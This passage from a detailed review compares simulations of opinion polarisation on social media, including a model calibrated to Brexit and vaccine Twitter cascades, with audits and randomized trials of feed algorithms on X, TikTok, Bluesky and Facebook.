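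Guaranteeing every creator slightly more than 10% would prevent this, but it would also promote a third creator whom hardly anyone wants. A guarantee based on how much users value each creator would keep the niche creator without promoting the third. However, De Pasquale and colleagues point out that the unpopular creator might be the only one representing some viewpoint, and keeping them could then help reduce polarisation.

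### Three ways to reward novelty

A proposal to "reward novelty" could mean favouring recent items, original posts or unfamiliar viewpoints, and the models have different implications for each.

Favouring recent items changes when people see a post but not its content. In Perra and Rocha's simulations, newest-first feeds left the overall shares of two opinions stable but could produce echo chambers. Users in Oliveira and colleagues' model always take the newest item, so the model offers no comparison with other feeds. None of these simulations lets creators respond to the reward, for instance by posting more often. If they did, frequent posters would take up more of the feed, and the effect on opinions would depend on who they were.

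Favouring original posts over reposts is the policy closest to raising the innovation probability. In *What Content Gets Amplified Directly Reflects a Platform's Values*, a commentary for the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily*, Wang Yuxin (2026) urges platforms to direct more traffic to high-quality original content. Oliveira and colleagues' results suggest that more new content can prevent a split, but only when that content doesn't depend on what the audience rewards. If creators learn to make what their own camp likes, original posts could be just as one-sided as the reposts they replace. None of the models described so far combines reposting with creators who learn from feedback, so this policy remains untested under the conditions it would face.

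Showing people unfamiliar viewpoints reduces division and somewhat lowers engagement in the models where content only attracts, but it can speed up polarisation in Lin and colleagues' model, where disliked content repels. These simulations don't test the separate policy of rewarding creators for expressing unfamiliar viewpoints. A platform could also reward posts that people on both sides like. Konovalova and colleagues' results with an evenly spread audience suggest that this might make creators more moderate even if no reader changed their mind, but their model doesn't include a feed that rewards such posts.

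## Fitting the model to Twitter data

The simulations so far used invented networks and hand-picked settings. To see which settings might resemble a real platform, Oliveira and colleagues fitted the model to two Twitter debates. They searched for the settings whose simulated cascades were closest in size to the real ones. With those settings, the bimodality coefficient of the simulated users' opinions ended above 5/9 for both debates. They conclude that settings that produce realistic cascades also polarise opinions.

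### The data and the search

The data come from Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2022), in *Cascade-based Echo Chamber Detection*. One dataset covers the Brexit referendum from May to July 2016, and the other covers arguments about vaccines in Italy in 2018. Oliveira and colleagues describe them as follows:

| | Brexit | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 7,589 | 14,315 |
| Follow links | 532,460 | 1,714,180 |
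| Cascades | 19,963 | 43,923 |
| Smallest and largest cascade | 2 and 256 users | 2 and 1,468 users |

Minici and colleagues list only 21,312 vaccine items because they kept only tweets that their software could confidently assign to one side. Oliveira and colleagues probably used the cascades from before this filtering. The two papers' counts match for Brexit, so the Brexit data probably leave out neutral tweets. The model, however, creates new items across the whole opinion scale.

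Each simulation started with the real follower network and with opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1. Users followed the conflicting posting rule and could rewire their links.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance measures how closely the simulated cascade sizes match the real ones. If 70% of real cascades and 68% of simulated ones involve at most three users, the gap at size three is 0.02. The KS distance is the largest such gap at any size, so a distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical.

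To make this distance as small as possible, Oliveira and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of settings, keeps the ones that fit best, and mixes and randomly alters them to produce new candidates. They ran a separate search for each feed size, up to 45 items. The best fits were:

| | Range searched | Brexit | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation probability (μ) | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.658 | 0.093 |
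| Recommendation control (φ) | 0 to π | 1.366 | 2.863 |
| Opinion step (Δ) | 0 to 1 | 0.373 | 0.724 |
| Rounds | 150,000 to 650,000 | 637,900 | 647,400 |
| Feed memory (α) | Fixed in each search | 27 | 29 |
| KS distance | | 0.0036 | 0.0139 |
| Final bimodality coefficient | | 0.892 | 0.623 |

Both distances are well below 0.05, which Oliveira and colleagues describe as a common standard for a good fit. Both searches ended close to the maximum number of rounds, so longer runs might have fitted the cascades even better. But the bimodality coefficients hardly changed when the researchers ran the best-fitting simulations for much longer.

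### Nearly opposite feeds

The two values of φ describe very different recommendation rules. The table shows the probability that a follower receives a post under each.

| Distance between author and follower | Brexit fit | Vaccine fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 76% |
| 1 | 96% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 92% |

Adding π/2 (about 1.571) to φ exactly reverses the filter, so the two fitted values, which differ by 1.497, describe nearly opposite filters. If φ represents Twitter's algorithm, the platform hid like-minded users from each other in the Brexit debate and preferentially showed them to each other in the vaccine debate. Such a reversal seems unlikely, even though the debates differed in topic, country and year.

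The fitted value of φ may have another explanation, because φ also affects how many posts get through and therefore how far items spread. With evenly spread opinions, the Brexit filter would deliver 44% of posts and the vaccine filter 58%. A search based only on cascade sizes can therefore arrive at a φ that produces the right volume of posts, whether or not the filter selects the right people.

### What cascade sizes reveal about opinions

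A model can produce realistic cascade sizes without representing opinions. *The effects of network structure, competition and memory time on social spreading* (Gleeson, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2015) models users who either invent a hashtag or copy one they have seen, with no hashtag more appealing than another. The model matched the popularity of hashtags from Spain's 2011 protest movement reasonably well. A good match to cascade sizes is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of how opinions change.

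In Oliveira and colleagues' experiments on the two-community network, the largest cascades followed similar patterns under conflicting and aligned posting, but aligned posting could bring the camps together. The calibration tested only conflicting posting. Aligned posting might have fitted the cascades about as well and produced a distribution of opinions with a single peak.

Some of the split may also come from links that real users had already formed, because the simulations started with the real networks. Minici and colleagues found two well-separated communities with opposing views in the Brexit data. In the vaccine data, they found two echo chambers and two more mixed communities, one of which contained the main news sources. Running the fitted settings on a random network of the same size would show how much the real links contributed.

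### The cascades that the fit misses

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that the model doesn't reproduce the largest cascades well. They say it captures at least 99% of the observed cascade sizes and suggest that the rest may reflect bursts of activity that the model misses because all simulated users are equally active.

The simulation can fail in this way and still have a low KS distance. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) explains that the measure is most sensitive near the middle of a distribution and relatively insensitive to the extremes. In the vaccine data, a distance of 0.0139 corresponds to about 600 cascades, so the 600 largest could all be much too small in the simulation without increasing the distance. For Brexit, the number is about 70.

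The missing cascades matter because they reach the most people. The earlier explanation of how reposting could divide users also relied on a few items that spread much further than average, so the calibration can't test that explanation if it gets those items wrong.

The KS distance also compares only proportions, not the total number of cascades. Under conflicting posting, users post half of the new items they consider, so new items would start about 30,000 cascades in the vaccine simulation. That is fewer than the 43,923 in the data, even before removing items that only one user posted. In the Brexit simulation, new items would start about 210,000 cascades, more than ten times the number in the data, although many of these would stop at a single user.

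### Checking the share of new content

Gleeson and colleagues also divided the number of different hashtags by the total number of times people used them, which gave 0.055. This is an upper limit on the innovation probability, μ, because some hashtags that seem new were already circulating before data collection began. Their fitted value of 0.033 is consistent with this limit.

Oliveira and colleagues made the same calculation in their preprint, dividing the number of cascades by the sum of their sizes. For vaccines the limit is 0.144, which is consistent with the fitted 0.093. For Brexit it is 0.272, less than half the fitted 0.658.

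They attribute the mismatch to how the Brexit data were collected. The original dataset had no retweets, so Minici and colleagues gathered them later, including only those with at least one of the 100 most used hashtags, from users with at least five tweets. Some cascades may therefore be incomplete.

But missing retweets make cascades look smaller, which raises the calculated limit. Restoring only those retweets would therefore put the limit even further below 0.658.

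A better explanation is that the data leaves out original tweets that nobody shared. Every cascade in the data has at least two users, so the calculated limit can't exceed 0.5, however much new content people posted. Each unshared tweet would add one to both the number of cascades and the total number of posts. Adding about 83,000 of them, roughly four for every Brexit cascade in the data, would raise the ratio of cascades to posts from 0.272 to 0.658. That many missing tweets doesn't seem implausible, but it means 0.272 isn't a true upper limit.

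Correcting the same omission would also raise the limit for vaccines, so the fitted value would still pass. But this is an easy test, because any μ between 0.01 and 0.144 would have passed.

### How well the data determine the settings

Different settings can fit the data almost equally well. Feed sizes below 30 gave similar KS distances, but the best-fitting values of the other settings sometimes changed with the feed size. For Brexit, Oliveira and colleagues found that μ and φ stayed fairly stable, while Δ and the number of rounds varied more. For vaccines, only φ was stable, so the fitted μ of 0.093 is not a reliable estimate of how much new content people posted about vaccines.

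To save time, the researchers ran the simulation only once for each combination of settings, so a combination could match the Twitter data well or badly by chance. They expected trying many similar combinations to make up for this, but they note that the search might still have missed the best one.

### Could one post move a person that far?

The fitted opinion steps are very large. One post moves a user's opinion by 0.373 in the Brexit data, or 19% of the scale, and by 0.724 in the vaccine data, or 36%. Three posts could take someone from total opposition to vaccines to total support.

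In Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment, being invited to follow a bot for a month moved Republicans by about 2% of the scale. The estimate for those who paid the most attention to its tweets was 10%. A single post in the vaccine simulation has more than three times that effect.

Oliveira and colleagues describe Δ as setting the simulation's time frame, together with the number of rounds, rather than as a measurement of persuasion. They explain that this is because the data are a small sample of Twitter activity and nobody knows how much real time one round represents. A simulated post could therefore stand for many posts that the sample missed. But the combined effect of many posts would vary from reader to reader, whereas the model moves everyone by the same amount. The researchers also count each simulated post as only one post when they measure cascades.

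Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues avoided large steps because they blur the final pattern. Large steps can also raise the bimodality coefficient on their own. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each post moved its reader's opinion up or down, so that posts had no consistent influence. Opinions that would pass −1 or 1 stop there, so users collect at the two ends. With steps of 0.724, half of all users would be at one end or the other at any given time in the long run.

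| | Opinion step | Coefficient from coin tosses | Coefficient in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit | 0.373 | 0.575 | 0.892 |
| Vaccines | 0.724 | 0.614 | 0.623 |

Both coin-toss values are above 5/9, even though the users in this example keep switching sides and never settle into camps. The vaccine result is almost the same as the coin-toss value, so it gives little reason to think the fitted model produced two lasting camps. The Brexit result is much higher and needs another explanation, such as two real camps or a lopsided distribution with a high coefficient.

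This calculation assumes that every post moves its reader by a full step, as in the published description. In de Arruda and colleagues' pseudocode, readers who are attracted to a post less than one step away move only as far as the post. Under that rule, the coefficients would differ, and vaccine users would often adopt a post's exact position after reading it once.

### Comparisons with real opinions

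Oliveira and colleagues say that the vaccine coefficient is consistent with earlier measurements of between 0.60 and 0.67, which Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made in a study of three American debates on Twitter. That study represented users' opinions by their links to news organisations with known political leanings.

| Debate | Users | Bimodality coefficient | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare | 8,703 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
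| Gun control | 3,963 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Abortion | 7,401 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found similar coefficients in some of their simulations with rewiring, although the two sides differed more in size in the real networks. The match was closest for abortion. They compared summary numbers and plots and did not fit the model's settings to the data. Their example simulation used uniform posting, while the later calibration used conflicting posting.

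These figures can't confirm the vaccine result because they come from different people arguing about different issues in another country. The Brexit coefficient of 0.892 is also far outside their range.

Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2022), in *The drivers of online polarization*, fitted models directly to opinions. Their data covered vaccines on Facebook, abortion on Twitter, and politics and news on Reddit and Gab. For each platform, they compared real and simulated versions of the map described earlier, which plots users' opinions against the average opinion of their contacts. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

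They compared three models that make different assumptions about persuasion:

| Model | How opinions change | Fit to the platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Valensise and colleagues | Users move towards contacts within a range of opinions that the algorithm selects and can shift towards the extremes | Best at capturing extreme polarisation |
| Baumann and colleagues | Contacts on the same side make each other more extreme | Good, except for the extreme polarisation on Facebook |
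| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Posts attract or repel readers | Best on Twitter and Reddit |

No model fitted all four platforms well. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' model fitted well only with rewiring, and its best settings had similar values of φ. These results support the model's usefulness for Twitter, but not its assumption about repulsion, because Baumann and colleagues' model also fitted Twitter well without repulsion.

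Valensise and colleagues also found that many different settings of the same model fitted almost equally well. For their own model, they tried 900 combinations of settings and examined the best 5% for each platform. On Reddit and Gab, the settings that determined users' initial opinions mattered most. When initial opinions can be adjusted to fit the data, a model may match the final opinions without explaining how they formed.

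A stronger test would fit the model to cascades and then compare its predictions with the opinions of the same users. Minici and colleagues' datasets would allow a small version of this, because the researchers labelled the positions of about 100 users by hand in each. The simulations start with random opinions, so they couldn't be expected to predict which side a particular user takes, but they could be tested on which users end up on the same side.

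## What experiments on real feeds have found

A simulation can't show that a feed changes anyone's opinion, even if it matches the sizes of real cascades. To test that, researchers have to record or alter what real users see. Their studies examine which posts ranking amplifies, whether it narrows the range of views people see, and whether it changes what they think. These are separate questions because an algorithm could favour angry posts without hiding opposing views, and hiding those views might not change anyone's mind.

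### What ranking amplifies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the feeds of 715 US users of X, collected through a browser extension in September and October 2024. The users also answered questions about their personal values, based on a psychological scale of 19 values such as tradition, caring and societal security. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then tested which posts from the accounts each user followed were more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

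They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the 19 values in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified. People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but the algorithm slightly favours the posts that don't. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was similar for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

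The study measured values, although press coverage presented its findings as evidence that X promotes posts that make people angry. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post may lead the algorithm to show a user more posts like it.

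Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result by saying users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Replies showed that pattern but made up only 6.8% of engagement, and likes and reposts showed the opposite. The evidence on individual behaviour is also limited, because it comes from 961 actions by 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

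The feed may also have changed since then. X's former head of product said the platform had cut recommendations of "rage bait" by an order of magnitude after the results came out, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report.

An earlier study of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025), compared tweets chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm with those in a reverse-chronological feed. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's choices, by 0.17 standard deviations, but these were reactions to particular tweets and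 may not have lasted.

Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter's algorithm favored like-minded accounts. The audit estimated the political leaning of the accounts that participants followed. For 51 far-left users, the algorithm amplified tweets by far-left accounts by about 22%, and the boost shrank as the political distance grew. The estimated reduction for tweets by right-leaning accounts was 11%, but the margin of error included no reduction.

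Both this audit and Epstein and colleagues' study examine how ranking treats posts from accounts a user already follows, which is what the receiving filter decides in the simulations. But their findings correspond to opposite settings. A preference for close allies resembles the smoother filter at φ = 0, while a preference for posts that clash with the reader resembles it at π/2. The real preferences are also much weaker than the simulated ones. In the audit, a far-left user was about 1.4 times as likely to see a tweet from a far-left account as one from a right-leaning account, whereas the smoother filter at φ = 0 would hide total opponents completely.

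Both results can be right, because Bouchaud and colleagues classified authors by their politics, while Epstein and colleagues classified posts by the values they express. An ally's furious attack on the other party would count as politically close in the first study and might count as a mismatch in the second. The receiving filter can't distinguish an author's politics from the values in a post.

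Such attacks are common in political feeds. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes an audit that used bots, each trained to behave like a supporter of one party. TikTok showed the Democratic bots more videos attacking Republicans than videos supporting Democrats. It also showed the Republican bots more videos attacking Democrats than videos supporting Republicans, and this imbalance was larger. These results make conflicting posting a more plausible description of political feeds than aligned posting, although what the bots saw depended on TikTok's selection as well as on what people chose to post.

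Researchers who audit commercial platforms don't control the algorithms. A trial on Bluesky avoided this problem because the platform lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Northwestern IPR's *Detox for social media* reports that, in an analysis of about 20 million posts, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content. More diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable for users.

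### Whether feeds narrow what people see

Amplifying hostile posts may show users more opposing views rather than fewer. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in X's chronological and algorithmic feeds in 2023. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds, which is still a small share. For Republicans and Independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. For posts by political activists, however, the algorithm favoured each user's own side.

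*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that most of what active adult Facebook users in the US saw on the platform came from friends who shared their politics, or from pages and groups whose audiences did. Only a small part of this content was about politics or news, and relatively few users saw content almost entirely from like-minded sources.

Reviews of this research disagree partly because "echo chamber" has several definitions. *Biased perceptions of public opinion don’t define echo chambers* cites a review of 28 studies that identified three components of an echo chamber: members think alike, they interact mostly with each other, and their beliefs grow stronger within the group. A study may test only one of these. In the simulations, the map of users and their contacts shows the first two, but measuring the third requires a record of how opinions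 changed.

Even studies of the same person can reach different answers. Suppose Ana follows ten accounts, nine of them on her side of an issue. Each ally posts once a day, and the one opponent posts six times. The platform also shows her five posts a day from opponents she doesn't follow. Ana reposts only allies and replies only to opponents.

| What researchers count | Share on Ana's side |
|---|---|
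| Accounts she follows | 90% |
| Posts from those accounts | 60% |
| All posts in her feed | 45% |
| Accounts she reposts | 100% |
| Accounts she replies to | 0% |

A study of follows or reposts would put Ana in an echo chamber, but a study of her feed would not. A survey could give a third result, because she might also count television, newspapers and conversations at work. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a 2023 review, reports that echo chambers are smaller online than offline, which studies of a single platform can't show.

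People also misjudge their own feeds. Epstein and colleagues asked users which values they thought the algorithm amplified. Their answers correlated slightly positively with their own values, at 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats, but the values the algorithm actually amplified correlated negatively with users' own values in both groups.

The bottom two rows of Ana's table illustrate a criticism by Keuchenius and colleagues that studies of echo chambers don't separate friendly from hostile contact. They used machine learning to label interactions in a Dutch cultural controversy on Twitter as positive or negative. In their title, they describe echo chambers as "defined by conflict, not isolation". On this view, two camps can stay divided while in constant contact, as they do under conflicting posting in the simulations.

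The newest review, *Consensus or conflict?* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026), examined 60 studies published between 2020 and 2025. It found more evidence, and more direct evidence, that recommendations change what people see than that they polarise attitudes. Only some of the studies directly observed the feedback loop in which a user's reactions alter later recommendations. The main search covered two databases and used terms such as "filter bubble" and "echo chamber", so it could have missed relevant trials, although a second search for "polarization" didn't change the conclusions. The review also doesn't cover the large trials of 2026.

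### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether X's algorithm changes political opinions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, about a quarter had previously used the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

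| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No significant effect |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No significant effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant effect | No significant effect |

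The numbers are in standard deviations. In more familiar terms, 25% of the users who turned the algorithm on called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people follow to explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect. Users who turned it off kept following the accounts they had found through it. Among those who turned the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, so they would have seen more conservative posts even if they had switched back. A lack of data doesn't explain the absence of an effect, since three times as many participants were in the part of the study that tested turning the algorithm off as in the part that tested turning it on.

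This is good but not conclusive evidence that a feed's effects can outlast it. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more likely to have a college degree. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but these users may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much control they like to have.

The opinions moved in one direction and didn't split into two camps. But the shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, Republicans and Democrats ended up somewhat further apart on these issues, even though they didn't come to dislike each other more. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

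The algorithm nearly doubled the conservative share of Democrats' political content. If distant posts repel readers as often as Oliveira and colleagues assume, Democrats should have become more liberal. The pattern looks more like bounded confidence, but the evidence is weak because the algorithm also changed much else in the feed. For example, news organisations' share of posts fell from 27% to 11%, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%.

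### Reranking hostile posts

Other researchers have changed particular kinds of content and left the rest of the algorithm alone. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, an early version of a 2025 *Science* paper, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 US users of X for ten days in the summer of 2024. The feeds were left unchanged for three days, and then a browser extension reordered the posts for a week.

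A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of an average feed. In one experiment, with 727 users, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 users, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed stayed the same.

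Users rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The range of uncertainty around each result nearly included zero. Hostile posts also made people angrier while they used the feed, by about 5 points out of 100, but this effect had gone by the final survey. Changing the feeds had no measurable effect on how much people liked or reposted posts, or on how much they used X.

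The second experiment shows that people can grow colder towards opponents by reading posts from their own side, whereas the posts in Bail and colleagues' experiment came from the other side. In the model, an ally's attack on an opposing item also tends to drive readers further from that item, but it changes their position on an issue, which Piccardi and colleagues did not measure.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and much longer trial. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of US users on Facebook, Reddit and X. The sample of 9,386 people included 2,729 in a control group, and the others each received one of five rankings:

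- The first moved constructive posts up, such as those expressing compassion or curiosity.
- The second did the same and also moved insults and outrage down.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about the two parties.
- The fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources, up to 15% of the feed.

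Taken together, the five rankings lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and all five estimates were in the same direction. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. The ranking that moved outrage down (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044) each had a statistically significant effect individually.

These effects are very small, and the evidence for them isn't overwhelming. Stray and colleagues registered ten outcomes in advance and found significant changes in three. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news didn't change. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, though dropout was similar under every ranking. Users also rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, mainly when their feeds included added news or posts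 that challenged stereotypes.

The rankings had little effect on how long people spent on the platforms. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. In the simulations by De Pasquale and colleagues, by contrast, more varied recommendations always reduced engagement.

### The 2020 election trials and the dispute over them

Researchers ran the best-known experiments on feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in partnership with the platforms' owner, Meta, and published the results in 2023. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this lowered engagement and changed how much political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. The trial that showed people fewer posts from like-minded Facebook sources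 had no measurable effect on how extreme their views were, even though it also reduced uncivil content and posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation.

The chronological trial led to a dispute about its control group. Around the 2020 election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. The trial therefore compared a chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, so readers could have overestimated how well the normal version protects people from misinformation.

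The criticism concerns what people saw, and doesn't show that their attitudes would have changed if Facebook had not changed its algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues' results raise a broader problem with the trial, which tested only the effect of turning an algorithm off. On X, turning the algorithm off had no effect even though turning it on did. Their explanation also fits studies in which people stopped using a platform completely, and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the ranking. In one of these, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation.

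### Which model settings the trials resemble

None of these trials changed exactly what a setting in the simulations changes. The table gives the closest match for each.

| Change to the feed | Closest model setting | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm on or off (Gauthier and colleagues) | Receiving filter | The real feed also adds posts by strangers, whom users may then follow |
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | Removing the receiving filter | Posts still compete for users' attention |
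| Fewer posts from like-minded Facebook sources | Receiving filter, with fewer posts from close allies | The trial changed a third of such posts and left the rest |
| Fewer or more hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | Posting rule, with fewer or more attacks | Users' friends went on posting as before |
| Added news (Stray and colleagues) | Higher innovation probability | Credible news isn't spread evenly over all positions |
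| No reshared posts on Facebook | Higher innovation probability | Only the participants' feeds changed |

The experiments also measured different outcomes from those in Oliveira and colleagues' model. Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues mainly measured dislike of the other side, which the model leaves out. The trials on X's algorithm and on like-minded sources measured political positions, which are closer to the model's opinions, but neither reported whether opinions formed two peaks.

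The experiment in the last row comes closest to testing the effect of fewer reposts on a real feed. As part of the Meta project, Guess and colleagues removed reshared content from people's Facebook feeds. Their paper's title gives the result: *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*. Stray and colleagues also list this experiment among the trials that had no effect on polarisation.

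People without reshares in their feeds did not become less polarised. The model doesn't clearly predict that they would, even though raising the innovation probability (μ) from 0.1 to 1 in Oliveira and colleagues' first experiment produced one group instead of two camps. There are three reasons for this.

First, the simulated users began with mixed opinions and random links, while Facebook users in 2020 already had settled views and like-minded friends. The simulated experiment that began with two camps is a closer comparison, and its only reported benefit from a higher μ came under aligned posting, with a feed that delivered posts.

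The type of new content differs too. Hiding reshares on Facebook leaves mainly posts that friends and pages write themselves. These are closer to the new posts in Zhao and colleagues' model than to the outside material in Oliveira and colleagues'. Adding news from varied sources more closely resembles outside material, and it slightly reduced affective polarisation. However, the two trials differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show which kind of new content reduces polarisation.

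Finally, the trial removed reshares only for its participants. Suppose a participant reads only like-minded allies and stops seeing reposts. By the earlier calculations, the allies' new posts would have no average effect under conflicting posting, but would draw the participant towards the centre under aligned posting. The finding of no effect therefore matches the model's prediction for conflicting posting and counts mildly against the version with aligned posting.

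### What a trial on individuals can miss

In almost all of these trials, the participants were scattered among millions of other users. The people they followed kept their usual feeds and went on posting as before. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures only the direct effect of different content, not what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a new feed makes each reader 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, and readers also pick up half of any change in the people they follow. In a small trial, those people don't change, so the researchers measure 2 degrees. If everyone gets the new feed, the total change, x, includes half of itself:

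x = 2 + 0.5x, so x = 4

The trial would have measured only half of the full effect. But readers might react against the change around them. If they moved half as much in the opposite direction, the equation would be x = 2 − 0.5x, and the full effect would be about 1.3 degrees, less than the trial measured. Stray and colleagues expect spillovers to strengthen their result, because less polarised users tend to share less polarising posts, but they have not tested this on a whole platform.

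If a feed has no direct effect on individuals, they have no change to pass on, so this kind of spillover adds nothing. The feed could then divide a population only in some other way, such as by changing whom people follow, as X's algorithm did, or what creators produce. Both changes could take longer than a trial lasts.

Averages can also hide a split. If a feed moved half of its users 0.1 to the left on a left-right scale and the other half 0.1 to the right, the average effect would be zero. Researchers can check for this by comparing the feed's effects on supporters of different parties, but that requires larger samples, and Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to do it reliably.

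A trial that found no effect still doesn't support the models, because its result fits equally well with a feed that polarises people only when everyone uses it and a feed that has no effect at all. Showing everyone more varied content reduces division in De Pasquale and colleagues' simulations but can increase it in Lin and colleagues', so almost any result from a trial on individuals would be compatible with one of these models.

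A better test would change the feed for whole communities that have few links to each other, then compare how opinions are distributed in each. The modellers would need to state in advance which communities should split. Such a trial would be expensive, because members of a community influence each other and so are not independent cases. A study of 10,000 people in 20 communities would have an effective sample size closer to 20 than to 10,000.
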